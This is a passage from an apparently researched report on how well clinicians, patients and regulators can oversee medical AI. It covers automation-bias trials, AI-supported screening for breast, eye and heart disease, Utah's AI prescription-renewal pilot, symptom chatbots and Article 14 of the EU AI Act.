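Other studies have compared physicians using AI with physicians alone and AI alone. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so many of the physicians who had access evidently failed to benefit from its better performance.

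Later systems helped more. *From Tool to Teammate* tested an AI customised for collaboration, which compared its assessment with the clinician's and commented on the differences. Clinicians who used it scored 9.9 points higher than those with conventional resources when the AI gave its opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when it gave it second. But they still did not clearly outperform the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

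A meta-analysis of 52 studies found the same pattern. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI, a physician writes in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner handed its work to the other. Hospitals that want to save physicians' time will be tempted to use the hand-off, in which the AI finishes its work and a physician then approves it.

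*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed 8,723 judgements by clinicians in six clinical settings and found even more one-sided results. In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. However, the scoring rewarded well-chosen probabilities as well as correct answers, and software may be better than people at giving probabilities. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found less uniform results, as clinicians using language models sometimes beat the model alone. It also found that documentation improved but still had factual error rates of roughly 26–36%, so the clinicians had let many errors through.

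### How physicians respond to wrong advice

A reviewer's veto can only help when the AI is wrong, but average scores also include cases where it was right. To measure how physicians do when the AI is wrong, researchers deliberately give them incorrect advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

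*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar experiment with brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that can burst. In some scans, an AI system had marked an aneurysm that was not there. The table shows how often readers rated these scans as unremarkable with and without the false mark.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: AI right | Mammograms rated correctly: AI wrong | Scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Scans rated unremarkable: false AI mark |
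|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience protected readers in both experiments. The false marks did not change very experienced readers' ratings of the brain scans, though that result comes from only 30 readings. When the AI was wrong about a mammogram, even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time. A reader deciding whether a marked spot is an aneurysm can look straight at the spot, while a BI-RADS rating sums up a whole image, and neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart.

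The mammogram results also suggest why a hospital might not notice that its reviewers are too inexperienced. Inexperienced readers were almost as accurate as very experienced ones when the AI was right, but much less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI were nearly always right, a hospital that compared its reviewers' overall accuracy would find them all about equally good.

A reviewer can also judge a case correctly and still follow an AI that is wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents rated breast images and chose what to do next while an AI system gave them a misleading estimate of the patient's risk. In 19% of the cases where residents had rated the image correctly, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI.

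Citations can make this worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about medical cases, first unaided and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 92% of the time if the model's answer had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if a cited source seemed to support it. When the physician had been wrong and the model was right, citations raised the rate at which physicians adopted the model's answer from 34% to 77%. So citations mostly made physicians more likely to agree with the model, whether or not it was right. Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate,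 and showing them a visual explanation of the advice did not undo the harm.

In 2025, the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether physicians trained in using AI would resist its errors. One group received error-free recommendations, and the other received recommendations containing deliberate errors. All the participants were free to ignore the recommendations, which came from ChatGPT-4o, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The group with flawed advice was also 18.3 percentage points less accurate in choosing the single most likely diagnosis.

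The trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable to automation bias. AI-Rx concludes that training does not overcome this bias, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show that the training was useless. Both groups received AI advice, so the 14-point difference is between physicians given good advice and physicians given bad advice. Physicians with no AI might have scored lower than either group.

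Seeing the patient may help physicians form their own opinion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers trained software to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by physicians who did not. It did little better than chance, so the physicians had apparently not just copied the chatbot's assessment. They may have judged for themselves because the patient was in the room, or they may have paid the chatbot little attention. A physician who reviews only a transcript cannot get information from the patient independently of the chatbot.

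### Breast screening, where readers can judge the image themselves

AI has worked well in breast screening, where it assists radiologists who could read the images without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram without AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two.

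Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, including those that screening had missed, were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI had reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

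The trial's success is compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' findings, because a screening programme can find more cancers overall even if its radiologists are poor at catching the AI's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues measured how readers respond when the AI is wrong, and they made it wrong in 30% of the later cases. If it were wrong in 2% of cases, the same loss of accuracy in those cases would lower the very experienced readers' overall accuracy by only about 0.7 percentage points, which the AI's help with all the other images can easily outweigh.

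Sorting the images may have helped too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that when AI sorts images by risk, cancer becomes more common in the pile a radiologist reads, which may unconsciously change how readily they report an abnormality. The higher prevalence could weaken the low-prevalence effect.

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, also resisted most of an AI's errors in a randomised trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologist adopted its error in a way that met the trial's strict definition of harm in only 12 of those. This definition may exclude some cases in which the pathologist would have been wrong without the AI, so pathologists may not have caught all of the other 108 errors. But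 they could examine the tissue themselves and compare their opinion with the AI's.

An emergency physician who cannot read a head scan has no opinion of their own to compare with the AI's. An AI tool that improves radiologists' results might also improve this physician's, because the tool is usually right, but the physician's review would contribute much less to the improvement than a radiologist's would.

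### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In December 2025 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax rules for companies that test AI, and it did so for the system's developer, a startup called Doctronic. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes how the system works:

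1. The patient confirms that they are in Utah and chooses from a list of medicines that a physician has previously prescribed for them.
2. The system reviews their prescription history and asks them clinical questions.
3. If it considers a renewal appropriate, it prepares one for the pharmacy. If it is uncertain, it refers the case to a physician.

At launch, the pilot covered 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and injections. A renewal cost $4.

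Accounts of the physician's role have differed from the start. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system would handle that class alone. On 7 January, Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) also reported that people would oversee the early renewals and that the system would later work autonomously, except in cases it referred to a doctor.

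By 28 April, the plan involved more human review. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), the pilot was in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviewed every decision before it went to the pharmacy. In a second phase, physicians would review decisions after they went to the pharmacy.

The dispute became public in April. On 20 April, a majority of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The board objected that the state had not consulted it, and argued that licensed practitioners should oversee refills. At a meeting in March, several members had said that the company was renewing prescriptions without seeing patients and was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Some worried about particular drugs on the list and about who would be liable for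 mistakes. Members also learned that physicians could not stop the system from renewing prescriptions they had written, because the choice belonged to the patient. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said he was very afraid that nothing would happen until there were some deaths.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. It said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, it had adopted many of their suggested safeguards, and a physician was checking every decision in the first phase. KUER noted that the state's reply did not give the reviewers' overall conclusions. State officials also argue that automatic renewals could lower costs, free up doctors and reduce the number of people who go without their medicine.

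Utah News Dispatch's *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (2026) reported that, on 4 May, state offices were still saying that physicians took part in every refill decision. On 6 July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) described the system as renewing prescriptions "without a doctor". That wording fits the planned later phase better than the first phase as the state had described it. The medical licensing board still wanted the pilot stopped. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), published the same day, reported that Utah had waived the legal requirements that would have prevented an AI program from handling prescriptions.

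Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Politico that the AI makes more checks than a physician in a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company's main published evidence is that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Those cases were not prescription renewals, and the company did the comparison itself. Agreement with physicians also cannot show that a system is safer than they are, because a safer system would have to disagree with them when they were wrong.

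The physician who reviews a prescription renewal has the skill to make the decision but has no contact with the patient, who may have forgotten to mention a new medicine or may look unwell in a way that the system's questions don't cover. Many physicians already renew prescriptions without an appointment, but they can often use their memory of the patient or a full medical record. A reviewer who sees little more than the system's questions and the patient's answers can check that the decision follows from the answers but can't tell if the answers are complete.

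Rejecting a renewal can also harm the patient. A patient who has to wait for an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets, so a cautious reviewer who rejected many sound renewals could cause the problem that the pilot is meant to solve. Rejections would be much less harmful if the patient could speak to a physician the same day, or if the reviewer could approve a week's supply in the meantime.

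The number of reviews limits how confident the state can be in the system before renewals become automatic. If physicians reviewed 250 renewals of one class of medicine and found no mistakes, the state could be 95% confident that the system's error rate was below about 1.2%, but only if the physicians would have caught every mistake. If they would have caught only half, the limit would be about 2.4%. An error rate that high might be acceptable for an antihistamine but not for a drug with a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a dangerous one. The state could test how many mistakes the physicians catch by inserting unsafe renewals among those they review, with a safeguard to stop the unsafe ones before they reached a pharmacy.

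Reviewing decisions after the fact, as planned for the second phase, would protect patients from only some errors. If the system renewed a dose that had become too high for a patient's failing kidneys, a physician who noticed a few days later could call the patient before much harm was done. But if the renewed drug interacted dangerously with a medicine the patient had recently started, the call might come too late. Patients would get their medicines sooner, but the physician could no longer stop a harmful renewal before the patient took the first tablets.

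## Medical AI used where nobody present can check the result

The physicians who check Utah's prescription renewals could make the same decisions themselves. Elsewhere in medicine, AI gives results that nobody present could have produced. A primary care clinic may have no one who can read a photograph of a retina, and no cardiologist can reliably tell from an electrocardiogram how strongly a heart pumps. A person at home who asks a chatbot about a headache may have no clinician to consult. These users can still accept or reject the result, but in practice they are choosing what to do next, and any evidence that the AI was wrong comes later.

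| Use | Accepting the result | Rejecting the result | What could show that the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening in primary care | Refer patients the AI flags and screen the others again in a year | Refer a patient the AI cleared, or don't refer one it flagged | An eye specialist's examination |
| Weak pumping inferred from an electrocardiogram | Order an ultrasound scan of the heart | Order no scan | The ultrasound scan |
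| Future disease predicted from a normal-looking scan | Screen the person more often | Keep to the usual schedule | Years of follow-up in many people |
| Advice about symptoms at home | Follow the advice | See a clinician anyway, or ignore a warning | A clinician's examination, or the course of the illness |

### Eye screening without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, which doctors call diabetic retinopathy. It may cause no symptoms early on, when treatment works best, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe how it works in a primary care clinic:

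1. A member of staff with about four hours' training takes four photographs of the patient's retinas.
2. Within seconds, the software checks whether the photographs are sharp, well lit and show the right area. If they aren't, the operator tries again, if necessary after giving the patient drops to widen the pupils.
3. Separate detectors look for known signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their findings.
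4. The system reports that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, that it has not, or that the photographs aren't good enough.
5. The clinic refers patients with a positive result to an eye specialist and screens those with a negative result again in a year.

A primary care physician who cannot read the photographs has no basis for disputing what they show, but may have information that the software was not given. If a patient complains of blurred vision, for example, the physician can reject a negative result and refer them anyway, which only adds one appointment. Rejecting a positive result is riskier, because then no specialist examines the patient.

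Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used wider photographs and scans of the retina's thickness. Among the 819 people with complete results, the system flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, it flagged 87.2% of people with more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). It flagged everyone with the most advanced form. Abràmoff has a financial stake in the company that makes the system.

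A negative result applies only to retinopathy. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. An eye specialist looking for retinopathy might have noticed the hollow. A negative result is therefore not enough for a physician to tell a patient that their eyes are healthy.

The technology has performed fairly well since then. *From validation to public health impact* cites a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies, in which sensitivity was 94% and specificity was 89%, counting only photographs good enough to grade. But results vary with the patients and the cameras. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, IDx-DR detected 95.9% of cases that needed referral but cleared only 68.5% of the others, so about half of its positive results were wrong.

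Evidence from routine use also comes from India, where Google's software had screened more than 600,000 people. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had American eye specialists grade a random sample of 4,537 photographs. The software referred every severe case in the sample, although it underestimated the severity of four. It failed to refer 3.7% of cases in a broader category of sight-threatening disease. The sample included only photographs on which three specialists agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily.

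Google's software also left 21% of the photographs ungraded, compared with 13% for the specialists, and referred those patients as well. This makes screening safer, because the cases the software cannot grade go to someone who may be able to. However, it left a third of the photographs of people over 60 ungraded, so many older patients still needed a specialist.

Patients can also reject a result by not going to the specialist. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes the ACCESS trial, in which young people with diabetes either had AI screening during a diabetes appointment or received a conventional referral. Of those with abnormal results, 64% in the AI group then saw an eye-care provider, compared with 22% in the other group. In Rwanda, giving patients an AI-supported result immediately instead of making them wait for a human one raised attendance from 39.6%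 to 51.5%, though about half still did not attend. T.Y. Alvin Liu, who studies such screening at Johns Hopkins, thinks an immediate result with clear instructions makes people more convinced that they need care, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026).

A different kind of scan can reduce unnecessary referrals. Swelling at the centre of the retina is hard to see in photographs, but optical coherence tomography (OCT) measures the retina's thickness directly. In a Hong Kong trial, *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema*, 276 patients whose photographs suggested swelling either went straight to a specialist or first had an OCT scan read by AI. Dave (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted OCT Screening May Reduce Unnecessary Diabetic Eye Referrals* that the extra scan cut the share of unnecessary referrals from 69.1%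 to 24.1%, and that every patient with swelling was referred. But the AI group included only about 42 patients with swelling, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 7%.

The second scan also does not help patients whose photographs look normal. In Abràmoff and colleagues' trial, OCT showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, and the reading centre had identified it from photographs in only six.

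### Inferring a weak heart from an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and clinicians use it to diagnose abnormal rhythms and heart attacks. To find out how well the heart pumps, they use an ultrasound scan called an echocardiogram. It shows the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A low ejection fraction often causes no symptoms at first, and early treatment can delay heart failure. Researchers have trained AI on ECGs from patients who also had echocardiograms, and it can now identify many people with a low ejection fraction from the ECG alone.

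EAGLE, a randomised trial, tested what clinicians do with such a result. The researchers assigned 120 primary care teams to receive the AI's results or to provide usual care, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). If the AI flagged a patient, the clinician received an email suggesting an echocardiogram. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* adds that clinicians got follow-up emails if they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for refusing. Negative results went into the patient's record without an email.

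*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial in a Taiwanese hospital, with patients whose doctors weren't heart specialists. The table combines that trial's counts with the EAGLE counts in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). The AI also analysed ECGs in the comparison groups, but clinicians did not see the results.

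| | EAGLE, primary care | Taiwan, hospital wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the AI flagged, clinicians alerted | 692 of 11,573 | 629 of 6,840 |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 343 (50%) | 231 (37%) |
| Scans that confirmed a low ejection fraction | 78 (23%), at 40% or below | 79 (34%), at 50% or below |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram without an alert | 253 of 664 (38%) | 248 of 583 (43%) |

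EAGLE's clinicians therefore ordered scans for only half of the patients the AI flagged, even with reminders. They would probably have scanned 38% of these patients anyway, so the alerts led to extra scans for about one flagged patient in nine. If the 349 patients without a scan had weak hearts as often as those with one, about 79 of them did. The true number may be lower, because clinicians could have had good reasons for not ordering a scan, but without the scans there is no evidence of whether they were right.

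In Taiwan, the alerts did not increase the number of scans, but they seem to have changed which patients were scanned. Among flagged patients, 34% of scans found a low ejection fraction when clinicians saw the alert, compared with 20% when they did not. Tsai and colleagues also found that doctors who received alerts consulted cardiologists more often about flagged patients. People who can't read the signal may therefore still contribute by combining the alert with what they know about the patient, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

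Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports that EAGLE led to five extra diagnoses overall for every 1,000 patients screened. Neither trial has shown that patients live longer or stay healthier as a result, and *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, notes that neither was designed to. In Taiwan, 4.3% of patients in the alert group and 4.5% in the comparison group died within 30 days. That difference could easily be chance, and 30 days is too short to see most of the benefit of early treatment.

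### What a second test can and cannot catch

An echocardiogram provides the check that the clinician cannot. It measures the heart's pumping directly, so it can show that the AI was wrong even if nobody understands why the AI flagged the ECG. But it only checks the patients who get one. Thao and colleagues took the AI's accuracy from earlier validation studies, in which the counts were:

| | Low ejection fraction | Normal ejection fraction |
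|---|---|---|
| AI flags the patient | 3,567 | 6,977 |
| AI clears the patient | 564 | 41,762 |

Suppose that every flagged patient in this group has an echocardiogram and nobody else does. The 10,544 scans find 3,567 weak hearts and correct all 6,977 false alarms, but the 564 patients whose weak hearts were missed are not scanned, so their results stay wrong. About 99% of all patients end up with the right result, but 14% of those with weak hearts are not told they have the condition.

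Scanning the patients whom the AI cleared would find the weak hearts it missed, but at a much higher cost. It takes about three scans to find one weak heart among flagged patients and 75 among cleared patients. At Thao and colleagues' price of $1,801 per scan, each weak heart costs about $5,300 to find among flagged patients and $135,000 among cleared patients. A hospital could scan a random sample of cleared patients to estimate how many weak hearts the AI misses, but that would help few of the people it missed.

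If clinicians follow up only half of the alerts, as in EAGLE, and choose them at random, the scans find about 1,784 weak hearts and the number missed rises from 564 to about 2,347. Rejected alerts would then cause about three times as many misses as the AI's errors. Real clinicians don't choose at random, so they would probably do better, but they would have to choose very well for their rejections to cause few misses.

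Clinicians who order tests on their own suspicion catch some of the cases the AI misses. In EAGLE's alert group, 1,879 of the 10,881 patients whom the AI cleared had an echocardiogram anyway, and 24 of them had a low ejection fraction. That was almost a quarter of all the cases found in the group. Clinicians would catch fewer of these cases if they took a negative AI result as proof that the heart was fine. There was no sign of this in EAGLE, where clinicians scanned about 17% of cleared patients whether or not they could see the AI's results. They might behave differently after years of using a system they trust.

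### When no second test can settle the matter

An echocardiogram can show on the same day that the AI was wrong, but other findings are harder to check. Suppose an AI system reports early pancreatic cancer on a CT scan that looks normal to radiologists. A further test could confirm the report by finding a tumour. If it finds nothing, the AI may have been wrong or the tumour may still be too small to find, and the physician has to decide whether to test again in a few months.

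Most such alerts would also be false if the cancer were rare. Suppose that 10 people in 10,000 have it, and the AI flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 8 people with cancer and about 500 without it. A physician who cannot see what the AI found in the scan cannot tell which 8 have cancer, so whether to act on the alerts depends mainly on how safe and accurate the next test is.

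Predictions are even harder to check. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers* describes an AI system that examines photographs of eyes with no retinopathy and predicts who will develop it within two years. Between a patient who later developed the disease and one who did not, the system would score the first higher 79% of the time in the developers' own data, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 70% in data from elsewhere, where the system had only one photograph per eye. No prospective study has tested whether clinics can safely use these scores to decide how often to screen people.

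One patient's outcome cannot show that an AI's risk estimate was wrong. If the AI estimates a 10% risk, about one in ten such patients should fall ill, so either outcome is consistent with the estimate. An error is visible only across many people, for instance if 300 of 1,000 people with a predicted risk of 10% fall ill, rather than about 100. The physician can choose a screening schedule that would be reasonable even if the estimate were somewhat wrong, but cannot check the estimate.

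### Whether explanations make the signal readable

Some AI systems produce a heat map, which colours the parts of an image or ECG that most influenced the result. In theory, a clinician could use the map to check the AI's reasoning, but only if they can recognise what it highlights.

Retinal photographs are relatively easy for specialists to check because they can see the signs of disease. If a map highlights a red spot, an eye specialist can see whether it is a bleed. Abràmoff and colleagues report that a shiny membrane, common in younger people, can be mistaken for fatty deposits. A specialist who knew where the software had found deposits might catch that error quickly, but a primary care physician might be unable to tell the two apart.

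Even a specialist may be unable to tell from the map whether the AI has read an ECG correctly. Suppose the map highlights part of a heartbeat that looks ordinary to a cardiologist. It should look ordinary whether the AI has found a real sign that people cannot see or has made a mistake, so the map does not help the cardiologist decide which has happened. The cardiologist can use the map to catch a few errors, such as when the AI has relied on a stretch of the recording where an electrode came loose, but a map over a clean recording does not show that the result is right.

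In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a visual explanation did not undo the harm from biased AI advice. This supports the same conclusion, although the clinicians in that experiment could assess the cases themselves. A direct test would show clinicians heat maps for correct and incorrect ECG results and count how many of each they rejected. If they rejected both equally often, the maps would not be helping them check the results.

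Clinicians can make better use of the system's track record. In EAGLE, 23% of the flagged patients who got an echocardiogram had a low ejection fraction. A physician who knows this can decide whether to order the test without understanding the ECG. Ordering it makes sense if finding a low ejection fraction is worth more than the cost of about 4.4 echocardiograms, or roughly $7,900 at Thao and colleagues' price.

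### Patients who decide alone

A patient who asks a chatbot about their symptoms has to describe them, understand the reply and decide whether to act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person who falls ill at home, and four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each one. The researchers gave the scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK, who had to name the relevant conditions and choose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

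When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, they did much better than the people who consulted them:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right response about as often as people using the models, and had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

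In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, partly because people left out important details. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

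Even more was lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. People's final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. They shortened the list but were hardly better than chance at choosing which conditions to keep. The transcripts can't show whether they misunderstood the correct suggestions or understood them and found others more convincing. Someone who was really ill might also have tried harder than a volunteer paid £2.25.

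Patients can accept bad advice as well as overlook good advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), members of the public rated medical answers from doctors, along with high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers from AI. They could not tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers (slightly higher on average, though that difference could be chance), so they would have had little basis for rejecting wrong advice.

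More recent work also found that patients are poor judges of quality. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated several models similarly favourably, and the ChatGPT answers that five physicians considered more accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026), 802 American adults used Google chatbots to prepare for medical appointments, and their ratings of the conversations did not significantly correlate with clinicians' ratings. The people in that study, at least, were preparing to see a clinician who could correct the chatbot's mistakes.

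The first problem, getting the right information from the patient, looks easier to solve. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a Google chatbot. One left people to decide what to tell it, while the other four interviewed them about their symptoms. Among people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate. The chatbot's lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. But the study did not measure whether people believed the diagnosis or acted on it sensibly, so it does not address the second problem Bean and colleagues found.

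Testing medical AI with simulated patients instead of real people can hide both problems. When Bean and colleagues had an AI system play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did.

Newer models still make errors even when no patient is involved. In a 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health, the system responded to more than half of the emergency cases by advising the patient to get checked within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). In borderline cases, it was also much more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care, if the message said that friends or family had played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests may account for part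 of the failure.

A patient who cannot judge a diagnosis can still notice some warning signs, such as a headache suddenly getting worse or their neck becoming stiff. If the chatbot lists the changes that should send them to hospital, they can later reject its reassurance for a reason they understand. This only works if the list is complete. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported on three models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes missed warning signs and advised less urgent care than the patient needed.

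## What the law requires of overseers and who is held responsible

Lawmakers often respond to the risk of AI errors by requiring a person to oversee the system. They must then decide what that person must be able to do and who is responsible if an uncaught error causes harm. Both decisions are hard when the overseer cannot perform the task, because the overseer may have every power the law requires but be unable to tell when to use it.

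### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mainly requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The aim of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies that list, from the European Commission's *Article 14*, to the emergency physician who cannot read a head scan.

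| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What the physician can do |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Learn its error rate, and notice if it flags every scan, but not if it misses one bleed |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Know about the bias, but have no reading of their own to compare with the tool's |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Understand what an 8% probability of bleeding means, but not whether it is right for this scan |
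| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refuse the result and call a radiologist, but only guess if they reverse it |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Stop using the tool |

The physician can refuse or stop the system but lacks much of the understanding needed to judge when to do so. The clause on automation bias helps little. A regulator can check whether a provider's training material mentions the bias, but cannot easily check whether a tired physician kept it in mind. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of the bias in a system's design and the setting where people use it.

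The Act separately requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not define competence as the ability to do the system's task. A hospital could therefore argue that an emergency physician who has studied the tool's limits is competent to oversee it. A regulator could reply that someone who cannot recognise a missed bleed is not overseeing the tool effectively.

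Chiodo and colleagues argue that the word "effective" rules out trivial monitoring, in which the person can only let an output through or block it. That seems too strict, since clause 4(e) mentions a stop button. A better test would be whether the overseer blocks the right outputs often enough to improve results.

Article 14 requires people to confirm the output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. This requirement suits a task that people can do themselves, though Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers made many mistakes at it. It would not help with a head scan that neither reviewer could read.

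In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, warns against assuming that an overseer's formal authority is enough. It says people may feel unqualified to challenge a system that works with highly specialised data, or fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to be right. The EDPS also rejects the assumption that human supervision stops a decision from being automated. Police in Durham, England, for example, used a tool called HART to assess suspects' risk of reoffending, and officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is in effect deciding. A hospital that followed this advice would plan as if the AI tool, not the emergency physician, decided which patients needed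 treatment for a bleed.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a credit score that a lender relied on heavily, even though the lender made the final decision. A court might reason the same way about a clinician who always follows an AI tool, although the law treats medical decisions differently from credit decisions in some respects.

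### When the EU duties apply

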